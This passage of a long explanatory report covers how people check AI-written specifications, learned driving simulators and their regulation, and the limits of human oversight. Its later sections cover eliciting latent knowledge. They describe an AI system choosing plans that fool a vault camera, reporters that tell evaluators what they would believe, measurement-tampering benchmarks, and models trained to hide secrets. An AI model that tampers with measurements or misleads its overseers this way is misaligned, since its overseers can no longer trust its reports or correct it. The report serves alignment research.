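If a person checks ten randomly chosen cases and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 26% (1 − 0.05^(1/10)) at the 95% confidence level. Well-chosen tests reveal more than random ones, but TiCoder can choose only among tests that distinguish between the programs it already has. If all those programs make the same mistake, every test of that mistake scores 0, and the user may never see such a test.

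Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026), in *DevIntent*, measured what stated tests can miss. They removed some requirements from the descriptions of 49 programming problems and kept those requirements as hidden tests. Programs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 passed more than 92% of the stated tests but broke the unstated requirements in 54.5% and 63.5% of the problems, respectively. The models had no sure way of knowing those requirements, so the failures reflect the limits of the stated tests more than the models' ability. A user who checked only the stated tests would have approved many programs that didn't do what the user wanted.

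Examples can help people check a specification, but they can't simply replace it, because a general rule also covers cases that nobody tried. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) defines its title term as the automatic translation of what a user wants into specifications that a computer can check, from single tests to full logical contracts. Lahiri, who also worked on TiCoder, argues that the main difficulty is checking the specifications, because only the user knows what they want. The article proposes two measures based on examples that the user has approved. A specification is sound if it accepts all the correct outputs, and its completeness is the share of deliberately altered outputs that it rejects.

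Lahiri applies these measures to another specification for finding shared elements, which GPT-4 wrote and expert reviewers had labelled "strong". It requires every element of the result to be in both lists, with no repeats. For [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the correct output is [2, 3], which it accepts. Now try four altered outputs:

- [2, 5] fails, because 5 is not in both lists.
- [2, 2, 3] fails, because 2 appears twice.
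- [2] passes, although 3 is missing.
- The empty list passes, because it contains nothing that could break a rule.

On these four outputs, completeness is 50%. The specification must also require that every element in both lists be in the result. Automated checks of this kind found five specifications with errors that human labelling had missed. Someone still has to supply correct examples, and the method finds a gap only if the specification accepts one of the altered, incorrect outputs.

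### How well AI-written specifications match intent

Newer language models can write specifications that a checker accepts, but these often fail to match the request. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models a written requirement and a program, without saying whether the program was correct. The models wrote a specification that was valid in form and faithful to the requirement for only 24% to 26% of 903 faulty programs. The best model, GPT-5.5, may have done better, because its specifications were often too complex for the researchers to classify. The researchers also ran all the models with extended reasoning turned off.

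Between 4% and 9% of the faulty programs, depending on the model, passed verification against the AI-written specification. More than half of those specifications repeated the program's mistake. For example, if a program wrongly counts a shared element twice, the specification may require the double count. The average share of faithful specifications rose from 25% to 29% when the model worked out the requirement before seeing the code, then revised its specification using feedback from the checker and an AI judge.

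Other measures are harder to interpret. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) reports that even leading models rarely succeed on benchmarks that require them to prove their specification equivalent to a reference version. Part of the difficulty is the proof, so a model can fail even when its specification is right. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students trained in a specification language rated AI-written specifications about as highly as the reference ones. These ratings are weak evidence of correctness because programmers accept many wrong assertions.

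Of the reviewer aids these studies measured, only TiCoder's tests clearly improved people's accuracy. Hurley and colleagues suggest, but have not tried, using software to show people paths that only just satisfy a specification. This is possible because STL can measure a path's margin, meaning how close it comes to breaking a rule. For the requirement to stay below row 4, the margin is the smallest value of 4 − y from step 0 to step 20. Such paths would help a reviewer judge whether a limit is in the right place. They might not reveal that the limit stops applying too early, since nothing the robot does after step 20 affects the margin.

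### From specifications to world models

The robot experiments come closest to an audit of a world model, but they tested only part of what an auditor would do. Participants knew exactly how the robot could move and what counted as winning, while an auditor would often have to judge the rules of movement as well. Professional auditors would also have more time, know the subject better and face consequences for mistakes, so neither 45% nor 65% is a good estimate of their accuracy. They would probably still find it hard to notice a case that a rule fails to cover, since that difficulty doesn't depend on the notation.

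TiCoder's results carry over less easily to world models, because its users were answering questions about what they wanted. A water engineer can decide that a tank must never hold more than 1,000 litres, but may be wrong about whether a tank at 975 litres will reach 995 or 1,010 in the next minute, because that is a question of fact. Somebody can look up the answer if the waterworks has recorded a similar minute. A reviewer of a world model should therefore compare its predictions with records wherever they exist, and rely on judgement only for the rest.

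TiCoder's way of choosing questions could also work for world models. An AI system could write several models of the tank and ask the engineer about a situation where their predictions differ, much as ReQueST looks for rollouts on which its reward networks disagree. None of these studies tested this on a world model. Also, if every model assumes normal pressure in the pipe, the system won't ask the engineer about storms.

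## Signing off on simulated driving tests

Driving companies have plenty of records to compare a simulator with. Waymo (2026), Alphabet's robotaxi company, says its cars have driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver. But a claim that the cars are safe has to cover rare events too, and those miles include few tornadoes and presumably no encounters with elephants. In February 2026, Waymo announced a learned simulator that can generate such events. Someone then has to decide how much the generated drives prove about real driving.

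### How Waymo generates a drive

The Waymo World Model is adapted from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates explorable worlds from text. According to Waymo, most simulators in the industry are trained only on their makers' own road recordings. Genie 3 was trained on a very large and varied set of videos, so it can generate situations that no Waymo car has encountered. Waymo trained it further to produce camera images and lidar data (distances measured with laser pulses). Waymo's driving software then receives both, much as it would from a car's sensors.

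Engineers can control a scene by describing the weather, the time of day or an entire invented situation in text. Waymo's examples include a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture and a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex. For more exact control, engineers can change the road layout, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users.

Engineers can also change the driving inputs to replay a recorded drive with a different decision. If a car gave way to a cyclist at a junction, for example, they could test whether it could safely have gone first. Waymo gives this sort of question as one use of the model. Methods that rebuild a scene purely from recordings fail when the new route strays too far from the original, because the cameras didn't record what was there. The learned model fills in the missing views, but no recording shows how the cyclist would have reacted either. If simulated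 cyclists brake more readily than real ones, going first will look safer than it is, and the engineers may make the car less cautious.

The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into camera and lidar data. Waymo says this gives the highest degree of realism because the simulation comes from actual footage. That is fair for the camera images, but the model has to predict all the lidar data because a dashcam has no lidar sensor.

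Waymo uses simulation to prepare its software for rare events and describes the generated scenes as a "more rigorous safety benchmark". Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that the software will train in these simulated worlds. So the same simulator may help train the software and then test it.

### What a signature would mean

Anyone who accepts generated scenes as evidence of safety also accepts that the scenes are realistic, that they cover the cases that matter, and that the results carry over to the road. Waymo's announcement shows dozens of scenes but gives no measurements of realism, coverage, or how well results carry over.

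Realism is easiest to test where a recording exists. Waymo's cars carry both cameras and lidar, so engineers could give the model only the camera images from a drive, have it generate the lidar data, and compare the result with the real measurements. They should also compare how the driving software responds to generated and real data. If it detects 99% of pedestrians in generated fog and 95% in real fog, it misses five times as many in real fog, even if a person can't tell the two videos apart. There may be no recording of a tornado to compare against. Engineers can check some parts of the scene separately, such as how heavy rain affects lidar, but not the whole scene.

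To measure coverage, engineers list the conditions the car may face and count how many they have tested. Waymo's demonstration offers six times of day and five kinds of weather, which makes 30 combinations. Adding ten road layouts, ten kinds of road user and ten speeds makes 30,000. A simulator can run all of them, but the list may leave out something important, such as low sun reflecting off a wet road. The count can also be misleading if it records what engineers asked for rather than what the simulator produced. If they ask for snow and get a white road with the grip of a dry one, they will count snow as covered although the software has never been tested on a slippery surface.

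The most direct test of whether simulated results carry over is to repeat some of the scenarios on a test track. The results have to be compared scenario by scenario, because the totals can match even when the failures don't. Suppose a car passes 95 of 100 scenarios in simulation and 95 of the same 100 on the track, but no scenario is failed in both. Then the car passed in simulation every scenario that it failed on the track.

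One wrong physical assumption can undermine all three kinds of evidence. In Stanford HAI's *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge* (2026), the political scientist Amy Zegart describes a simulated city where rain makes the roads less slippery than it would in reality. A car trained there learns to drive too fast on wet roads but still scores well if its test uses the same simulation.

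Some numbers show how bad this could be. Ignoring reaction time, a braking car stops in a distance of

d = v² / (2μg)

where v is its speed, μ is the grip between tyre and road, and g is 9.81 m/s². Suppose the simulator sets μ at 0.7 for a wet road when the true value is 0.4. At 50 km/h, the simulated car stops in 14 metres and the real one needs 25. If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, the car stops with six metres to spare in the simulation, but on the road it hits the pedestrian at about 22 km/h. Running more simulated tests would only produce more passes.

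### The EU's credibility assessment

Before a company can sell a type of vehicle in the EU, a national authority has to approve it. Regulation 2022/1426, from August 2022, sets the rules for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, lets manufacturers use simulated tests as evidence if they first show that the simulator is credible. They have to set out their case in a "simulation handbook", which must cover:

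- what the simulator is for, what it assumes and where its limits are;
- which version produced which results, with a stored copy of every version used for certification;
- the data used to validate it, and the training and experience of the people who validate and use it;
- which settings affect the results most;
- how closely its results match real measurements, and why that is close enough for the test in question;
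- how uncertain the results are.

The regulation suggests metrics for comparing simulated results with real measurements, such as detection rates, vehicle positions and the moment braking starts. It requires a fuller assessment when an error could do more harm or when the simulated results have more influence on the driving system. If the results are uncertain, the manufacturer must add a safety margin.

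The approval authority must assess the handbook but can choose whether to carry out physical tests of the complete simulator. The manufacturer chooses the validation scenarios and argues for its own tolerance. In the braking example, a manufacturer that admits the grip could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7 would have to allow for a stopping distance of up to 25 metres. A manufacturer that wrongly believes the grip is between 0.65 and 0.75 would calculate 13 to 15 metres and add a margin of about a metre. Its arithmetic would be correct and its handbook complete, so an authority that only read the handbook might well approve it.

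The regulation is unclear about who judges the expertise of the manufacturer's staff. One sentence forbids the authority to "substitute its judgment" on their expertise "with that of the manufacturer". Read literally, this means the authority must judge their expertise itself. But the previous sentence bases the decision on the manufacturer's own demonstration, so the drafters may have meant that the authority should not replace the manufacturer's judgment with its own.

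These rules apply to any simulator but never mention learned ones. Some of the requirements suit a learned simulator well enough. A manufacturer must be able to rerun a simulation that involves randomness and get the same result, which a generative model can do if engineers save the random numbers it started from. A manufacturer that relies on another organisation's product must also explain why it trusts the product's quality. If Waymo sought EU approval based on these simulations, it would presumably have to explain why it trusts Genie 3's quality.

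Other requirements are a poor fit for neural networks. The manufacturer has to find the settings that most affect the results, for example by changing the model's parameters slightly and seeing what happens. One of those parameters might be tyre grip in a conventional simulator, but a large neural network probably has no single weight that represents grip. The manufacturer must also show that the code has no numerical or logical flaws, but a network can make wrong predictions even when its code has none.

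The hardest requirement to meet is that the validation scenarios must be enough to show that the simulator will "perform in the same manner" in other scenarios. A simulator built on the laws of motion gives some reason to expect this, since those laws apply to elephants as much as to lorries. A network trained on videos gives much less reason. It may produce a realistic image of an elephant, but nobody can infer from its performance on lorries that the elephant will move correctly.

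EU law also limits the damage from a bad approval by letting manufacturers register no more than 1,500 fully automated vehicles of each type per year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began to lift that limit in March, starting with cars that park themselves, but did not change the simulation rules. Manufacturers must also report serious accidents without delay and show every year that performance on the road is consistent with the assessment before approval. These reports can reveal a bad simulator, but only after cars have driven on public roads. The approval certificate that an official signs identifies the driving software but has no separate entry for the simulator, so anyone tracing a later accident to a simulation error would need the handbook and the stored versions.

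### The UN rules

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. There are two versions because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places that approve vehicles before sale, such as the EU and Japan. The other, a Global Technical Regulation, is for a broader group that includes the US and China. In December 2026 the rules stood as follows:

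| Rules | Status | Who assesses the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force | National approval authority |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Not yet in force | National approval authority |
| UN Global Technical Regulation | Established on 24 June 2026, but each country decides whether to adopt it | Assessor chosen under national rules |

The United Nations' official notice of Regulation No. 185 (2026) is dated 30 July. The regulation takes effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. The Global Technical Regulation passed with 12 votes in favour, including those of the US, China, Russia and the EU, and three abstentions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a final report on the development of the GTR* (2026).

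Waymo's driverless service runs in US cities. *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a post on the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech, explains that the US had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems as of May 2026. So none of the rules in the table requires an outside assessor to approve Waymo's simulations there.

Both UN versions require a safety case, a document that sets out claims, arguments and evidence that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The evidence is expected to come from simulation, test tracks and public roads. The rules rely more on this document, the company's safety management and monitoring after approval than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). This makes the assessor's judgement more important,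 because the assessor has to decide whether the safety case is convincing.

Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the passages of Regulation No. 185 on coverage. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in presenting the rules as demanding. Manufacturers must explain their methods, metrics and targets for "reasonable" coverage of the conditions in which the car is meant to drive. The assessor checks whether the simulated, track and road tests together are sufficient, and poor coverage is a reason to reject the safety case. But the manufacturer proposes the target, and "reasonable" is open to interpretation. In May 2026 the drafters discussed whether their definition of "other road user" should include animals, and some asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects.

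Shortly before the vote, the drafters also added a requirement to the Global Technical Regulation that manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulator, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026) records. The provisions that Foretellix quotes treat virtual tests alike, however the simulator was built, so they don't address the problems specific to learned simulators.

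Proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would let assessors run their own confirmatory tests in simulation, provided the tests are within the simulator's scope. This would save time and let them try dangerous situations. But an assessor who used the manufacturer's simulator would repeat the mistake in Zegart's example, because an error in the simulator, such as too much grip on a wet road, would also affect the assessor's tests. Assessors should therefore run some confirmatory tests on a real surface or in an independently built simulator.

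Regulators know that parts of this are unfinished. Participants in a workshop on virtual testing listed assessors' qualifications, credibility levels, uncertainty and safety margins as open issues, according to another GlobalAutoRegs summary. A reference document on AI is due in June 2027. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) reports that the guidance on the driving rules could be adopted in March 2027. Regulation No. 185 is due to take effect about two months before that.

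### Stanford's case for validating the environment

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) argues in a 2026 policy brief that governments need to regulate simulated environments in their own right. Zegart, one of its authors, says that rules for language models focus on what a system produces, and rules for agents focus on what it may do. Neither would catch the slippery road, because the simulator produces nothing illegal and takes no action itself.

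The brief divides world models into renderers, which make a scene look right, simulators, which reproduce its physics, and planners, which choose actions. It argues for stricter evaluation the closer a model gets to physical action or safety decisions, and concludes that no existing benchmark is adequate for approving a world model for safety-critical use. Fei-Fei Li, a co-author, says that leading models now get nearly perfect scores on simulated tasks but still have limited reliability in the real world. (Li also runs World Labs, which sells world models.) Li wants regulators to keep requiring rigorous field tests until measurement improves.

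HAI asks the US government to fund better evaluation methods and to use its purchases as leverage. An agency buying an automated vehicle would require independent tests, access to the simulated environment and real-world validation. This could work sooner than a new law, but it would affect only companies that want to sell to the government.

The brief has also prompted a more detailed proposal, Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment*, which would require whoever deploys a system to validate its learned environment for each intended use, whatever type of model it is. This matters for Waymo, whose model generates camera and lidar data. Someone might class that model as a renderer and ask only whether the scenes look right. Under the proposal, a model that helps to make a safety decision would also need evidence about its physics. The EU's rules already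 take a similar approach, basing the depth of assessment on the possible harm and the simulation's influence.

The proposal also requires real-world validation before anyone deploys a system trained in simulation, and a time-stamped record of what the system perceived, what it did, which simulator version was used and when people intervened. It ends with questions that a deployer should be able to answer, including whether anyone has independently tested transfer to the real world, who approved the evidence, and who can stop deployment if the evidence proves inadequate. For cars, EU Regulation 2022/1426 specifies who approves the evidence, but it leaves independent physical tests of the simulator to the authority's discretion. The proposal doesn't specify how much evidence would be enough. Its author argues that fixed requirements would be premature while the science is incomplete. That is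 reasonable, but officials who have to sign off on systems before then still need a threshold.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains the best-known legal description of a human overseer. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises what overseers must be able to do. They must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs, stay alert to automation bias, intervene, and disregard, override or reverse those outputs.

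These abilities mostly concern knowledge of the situation and power to change it, two of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. The other two are self-control and fitting intentions, meaning that the overseer wants to do the job well. Power is the easiest of the four to build. An engineer can add a stop button and test it in a minute, but can't ensure that the person responsible for pressing it stays alert to automation bias.

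Few makers have to comply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

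Type-approved vehicles are largely outside the Act even then. Under Article 2(2), only a few of its provisions apply to AI in products covered by certain older safety laws, including those on vehicle approval, and Article 14 is not among them. Article 109, which does apply, requires the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 14, into account when it writes detailed rules for automated vehicles. Article 14 can therefore influence a future version of Regulation 2022/1426, but it does not bind carmakers directly.

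The official who approves a simulated test isn't an overseer under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, because that person decides before the car goes into use. The simulator probably doesn't count as a high-risk system, since it is a test tool and never becomes part of the car. Still, the vehicle rules and Article 14 both rest on the assumption that a competent person with the right information and authority will notice when something is wrong.

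### How well overseers perform

The evidence for that assumption is poor. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 flying experiment in which people with an automated aid cross-checked less and followed recommendations they wouldn't have made themselves. In a 2020 study, dermatologists became less accurate after seeing a wrong answer from an AI system. Their training didn't protect them, which is a bad sign for any law that relies on expert overseers.

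In a 2022 critique cited by Mitchell and colleagues, Ben Green of the University of Michigan's School of Information made the most direct attack on such laws. Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and argued that people generally can't perform the oversight required. Worse, the promise of oversight can make a faulty algorithm acceptable and shift the blame to the person overseeing it. Green would require institutions to justify using an algorithm, and would require evidence that the proposed oversight works before anyone relies on it. For simulated driving tests, that would mean measuring how often assessors detect a faulty simulator. The published EU rules require evidence about the skills of the manufacturer's team, but the credibility assessment doesn't measure how well the authority's reviewers find errors.

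Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that oversight "degrades the overseer". They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that operators of automated systems lose practice at the tasks they must take over in an emergency. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents, whose users approve one step after another until they stop reading. They cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests.

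They also describe a feedback loop in which tired people approve whatever is easy to skim, and a system trained on their approvals learns to produce smooth summaries. The same could happen to a driving simulator trained on ratings from engineers who have watched generated traffic all day.

Their position paper reports no experiment of its own. Part of its evidence on AI comes from developers' accounts of their own work, and one much-discussed result, on reduced brain connectivity, comes from people writing essays with a language model. The argument also applies to some reviewers of simulated driving tests more than others. An official who assesses a few simulation handbooks a year isn't worn down by hundreds of approvals a day. The manufacturer's engineers who review generated scenes are much more like the developers in the paper, and their work goes into the handbook the official reads.

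Mitchell and colleagues dispute that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, because explanations can be wrong, people rarely study them in detail, and an explanation can settle people's opinions before they have judged for themselves. A simulation handbook is a long explanation written by the company that wants approval, so all three concerns apply to it.

### Checking the people who check

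Several of the paper's remedies would be simple to apply to simulated tests. For example, reviewers could write down their own judgement before they see the system's. An assessor who had written down 25 metres as a car's braking distance on a wet road would want to know why the simulator's figure was 14.

A company could also limit review sessions, move people between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI. It should not let anyone approve results if they benefit from the approval. It could track whether reviewers spend less time on each case while approving just as many, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this tracking is workplace surveillance, and that people may change their behavior to score well on the measure. A reviewer who knows that short reviews look bad can leave the page open after they finish reading.

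The most informative remedy is to plant known errors and count how many the reviewer finds. Suppose a company puts 20 faulty scenes, such as a lorry passing through a barrier, among several thousand generated ones. The reviewer catches 14, or 70%, and also reports 35 faults that nobody planted. If the reviewer catches real faults at the same rate, there were about 35 / 0.7 = 50 of them, and 15 are still in the set. With only 20 planted scenes, the true catch rate could be from about 48% to 85%, so the reviewer could have missed as few as 6 faults or as many as 38. Planting 100 would make the range much narrower. The estimate of missed faults will still be too low if the planted faults are easier to see than the real ones.

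Planted errors, breaks and rotation help reviewers notice visible errors, but they can't reveal that a simulated wet road has too much grip if it looks right, because even a perfectly alert reviewer can't see grip in a video. Checking grip requires braking a real car on a wet surface and measuring its stopping distance. The EU's approval authorities have the power to carry out physical tests, and they should use it routinely for learned simulators.

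## When a predicted outcome only looks good

Nobody can see grip in a video of a wet road, but a world model that correctly predicts where the car stops must have taken grip into account somehow. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report latent facts like this, which people can't observe directly. The problem is often called ELK, after the report's title.

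The ReQueST contractors could approve a scene because the simulator wrongly showed solid floor where there was a drop. Christiano and colleagues describe a different problem, in which the prediction is correct but the picture is still misleading.

### A diamond on camera

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses the example of a building called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. The building has too many devices for a person to operate well, so an AI system runs them. The system's world model, which the report calls the predictor, takes the camera's recent footage and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries out the plan. As in ReQueST, people judge the predicted videos and a reward model learns from their judgments. The system then searches for the plan that the reward model scores highest.

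A person can understand a simple plan for protecting a diamond, such as closing a door. Other plans have so many small steps that the person can judge only the predicted video, and approves the plan if the video ends with the diamond on its pedestal. But the video would look the same if the plan left a convincing copy there, or if the camera no longer showed the real room. The system can propose such a plan even if nobody designed it to deceive people, because it searches for plans that look good in the video, and some of those don't keep the diamond safe.

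Adding sensors helps less than one might expect. Suppose the system considers a million plans, of which 100 keep the diamond safe. Three sensors check the outcome, and each independently gives the all-clear for a tenth of the plans that fail. About 1,000 failing plans (999,900 × 0.1³) pass all three, so about ten out of eleven plans that look good lose the diamond. Christiano and colleagues favour many independent sensors, but they don't want people to have to keep adding them to protect the diamond from their own AI system.

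They would rather use what the predictor has already worked out. If the diamond is gone and the camera still shows it, a predictor that assumed a working camera would predict an image of an empty pedestal and be wrong. To predict the image correctly, a predictor has to distinguish this case from the ordinary one somewhere in its calculations. The report uses "knowledge" to mean roughly that some part of the calculation tracks the fact and makes the predictions more accurate.

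### Two reporters with the same training score

The proposed way to extract this knowledge is a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People would train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly in harder cases.

Training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator translates what the predictor represents about the room into human terms. A human simulator reports what a person would conclude from watching the predicted video.

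| What happens | What the camera shows | Person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| Someone takes it and visibly blocks the camera | Blocked picture | No | No | No |
| It is gone, but the picture looks perfect | Diamond | None in training | No | Yes |

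The first three rows are training cases, and both reporters match every label. The reporters differ only in the last row, which is the case that matters. People can't label it correctly because they can't tell it apart from the first.

Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. If people label 1,000 cases and get five wrong, a perfect translator matches 995 labels, while a perfect simulator matches all 1,000 because it makes the same five mistakes. Training would then favour the simulator.

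Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this argument into theorems. They define an answer y as honest if

Pr(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | o) for every other answer y′

where Y is the fact in question, o is what the system observes, and the probabilities are the system's own. An honest answer can therefore be wrong. They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes that a system can learn, every system that performs as well as possible will simulate the evaluator. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, a simulator remains possible as long as the evaluator would be wrong in some other situation and the training method has no preference between equally capable systems.

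The second theorem shows that training may produce a simulator, but not how likely that is. Developers might still avoid this by looking inside the system, or by finding a training method that favors the translator for some reason other than its answers. Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the system divide the world into the same variables, which makes their version of the problem easier than the original.

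### Two remedies and their counterexamples

The 2021 report tests ideas through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a situation where it would fail. One plausible failure is enough to reject the method, however unlikely the situation.

One proposal for getting better labels is to have a person operate the vault, try to mislead an onlooker about the result, and then label the case. The operator knows what happened. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator uses one of them. An onlooker who checks three at random will miss it 97% of the time, so a reporter that simulates the onlooker will get most of these labels wrong.

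The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a more thorough person who checks all 100. It matches every label, because the operator can only use weaknesses that people can think of. But it gives the wrong answer when a plan relies on a physical effect nobody knows about, even if the predictor has learned that effect.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a related method, in which a language model is trained on judgments from oversight of varying quality, each labeled with the quality of that oversight. In use, the model is asked for the judgment an ideal evaluator would give. If none of the training judgments come from an ideal evaluator, the model has to extrapolate, and it could give the judgment of a very careful person who still doesn't know about the physical effect.

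Another proposal in the report is to penalise complicated reporters. An honest translator only has to map the predictor's concepts onto ours, so it should be simpler than a human simulator, which has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the world.

The penalty can fail when the predictor is very large. As the predictor grows, the human model stays the same size, but the dictionary may keep growing. For example, the predictor might represent the room as atoms, and the reporter would then have to work out which atoms make up a diamond. Suppose the simulator takes a million numbers to describe, while the translator takes 100,000 for a small predictor and ten million for a large one. The penalty then favours the translator in the small system and the simulator in the large one. Researchers who tested the method only on small systems would conclude that it worked.

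In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, ran a contest for better proposals. It received 197 and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, totalling $274,000. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* had offered up to $50,000 for a single proposal. The contest brought new people to the problem and produced many partial ideas, but no accepted solution. ARC later said its approach centred on another open problem, which is how to formalise the assumption that quantities are unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise.

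### Catching false successes

Researchers can test methods on small models if they know the right answers and hide them from the method. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) does this with four text datasets that resemble measurement tampering, in which a system makes several measurements look right without achieving the result.

One dataset represents the vault as short Python programs. Each program starts with a "diamond" in a list, and later steps may remove it. Three measurements then test for properties that a diamond has, and in some programs all three are positive even though the diamond is gone. Another dataset consists of functions and tests. One function is supposed to add two numbers but doubles the first instead, so it passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4.

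The detection methods had a set of easy cases without tampering, where they could rely on the measurements. In harder cases, they had the measurements but not the true outcomes. The researchers scored each method by how often it would rank a random real success above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

One method trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to recognise cases where the three measurements disagree. Disagreement suggests that something has interfered with at least one of them. The method then applies the probe to cases where all the measurements are positive, in the hope that successful tampering leaves similar traces.

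This method beat simple baselines on the diamond programs, on stories about an AI system with a profit target, and on a third, more artificial text task. The paper is inconsistent about whether the best methods came close to the ceiling on the diamond programs. For the stories, a classifier trained on the true answers was almost perfect, and no detection method came near it. For the functions, no method closed much of the gap.

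The failure on functions is hard to interpret because the network there predicted individual test results poorly, scoring 0.77 on a similar scale, compared with 0.97 for the diamond measurements. A network that can't predict the measurements may also contain no information about the tampering, in which case there would be nothing to elicit.

### Reading what a model does not say

Other tests use language models that have learned to give wrong or incomplete answers. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment by Mallen and colleagues, who trained models to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as when the name "Bob" appeared. The right answer could often still be recovered with probes in the middle layers. This is evidence that a model can represent a fact that its output contradicts.

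In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a fact while denying knowing it. One gave hints about a secret word, one followed a coded instruction, and one gave advice that suited the user's gender. A smaller language model, acting as the auditor, had one guess at the word, five at the instruction and one at the gender, where a random guess would be right half the time.

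The most effective techniques in all three settings used only the model's inputs and outputs, for example by having it continue an answer someone else had begun. Techniques that read the model's internal activity also consistently helped the auditor, but not as much. These results are not very encouraging for the SmartVault. Having a model continue an answer works when the model can already put the fact into words, which a video predictor may never have learned to do. The secrets were also easy to name, since people already have concepts for a word or a gender.

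An activation oracle is closer to the reporter of 2021. It is a language model trained to take in another model's internal activity and answer questions about it in English. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that the oracles could recover facts that researchers had trained into a model, even though the text the model was processing did not contain them. The oracles had never trained on activity from models altered in this way, so the result is good evidence that they can generalise.

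It is harder to know when to believe activation oracles. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a finding that about half of the oracles' free-text answers are too generic to check. Suppose an oracle gives 100 answers, 50 of them are specific enough to check, and 45 of those are right. Its accuracy across all 100 could be anywhere from 45% to 95%. Another group reduced false answers by asking each question several times and keeping an answer only when most of the responses agreed, but that won't remove an error the oracle makes every time.

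More training on the subject of an audit can also backfire. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles trained on activity from models with a secret word could develop blind spots for particular concepts instead of becoming better at reading them. An auditor who asked such an oracle about one of those concepts might be falsely reassured when it found nothing.

All of this evidence comes from models that researchers altered on purpose. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that hidden knowledge is so easy to extract from earlier test models that success on them is little evidence that the same methods would work on more capable systems.

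### Scientist AI

These methods try to extract honest answers from a model that developers trained for something else. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes training a model to be honest from the start, and he founded the Montreal nonprofit LawZero to build one. His design, which he calls Scientist AI, is supposed to explain and predict the world without trying to change it. In *Introducing LawZero*, he compares it to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

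The 2025 version of the proposal has two main parts, a world model and an inference machine. *AI and World Models* (2026) explains that the world model assigns probabilities to competing theories instead of committing to one. The system can then estimate the effects of actions that another AI recommends and act as a guardrail against harmful ones.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a more exact design. Their predictor estimates

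P(y | x, D)

which is the probability that statement y is true, given a context x and a dataset D. Both x and y are in ordinary language, mathematics or code.

Before training, software sorts the data into facts and "communication acts". In the vault example, "the camera recorded a picture of a diamond at noon" is a fact, because it is a direct measurement. A guard's message that the diamond is safe is a communication act, which records only that the guard wrote it. "The diamond is in the vault" is a hypothesis, and the predictor must estimate its probability from the camera recording, the guard's message and everything else in the data. For each claim in the data, the system must consider its truth as one possible reason somebody made it.

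A user can then ask whether the diamond is there, rather than whether a guard would say it is. This is meant to address the human simulator, which doesn't distinguish between the two questions.

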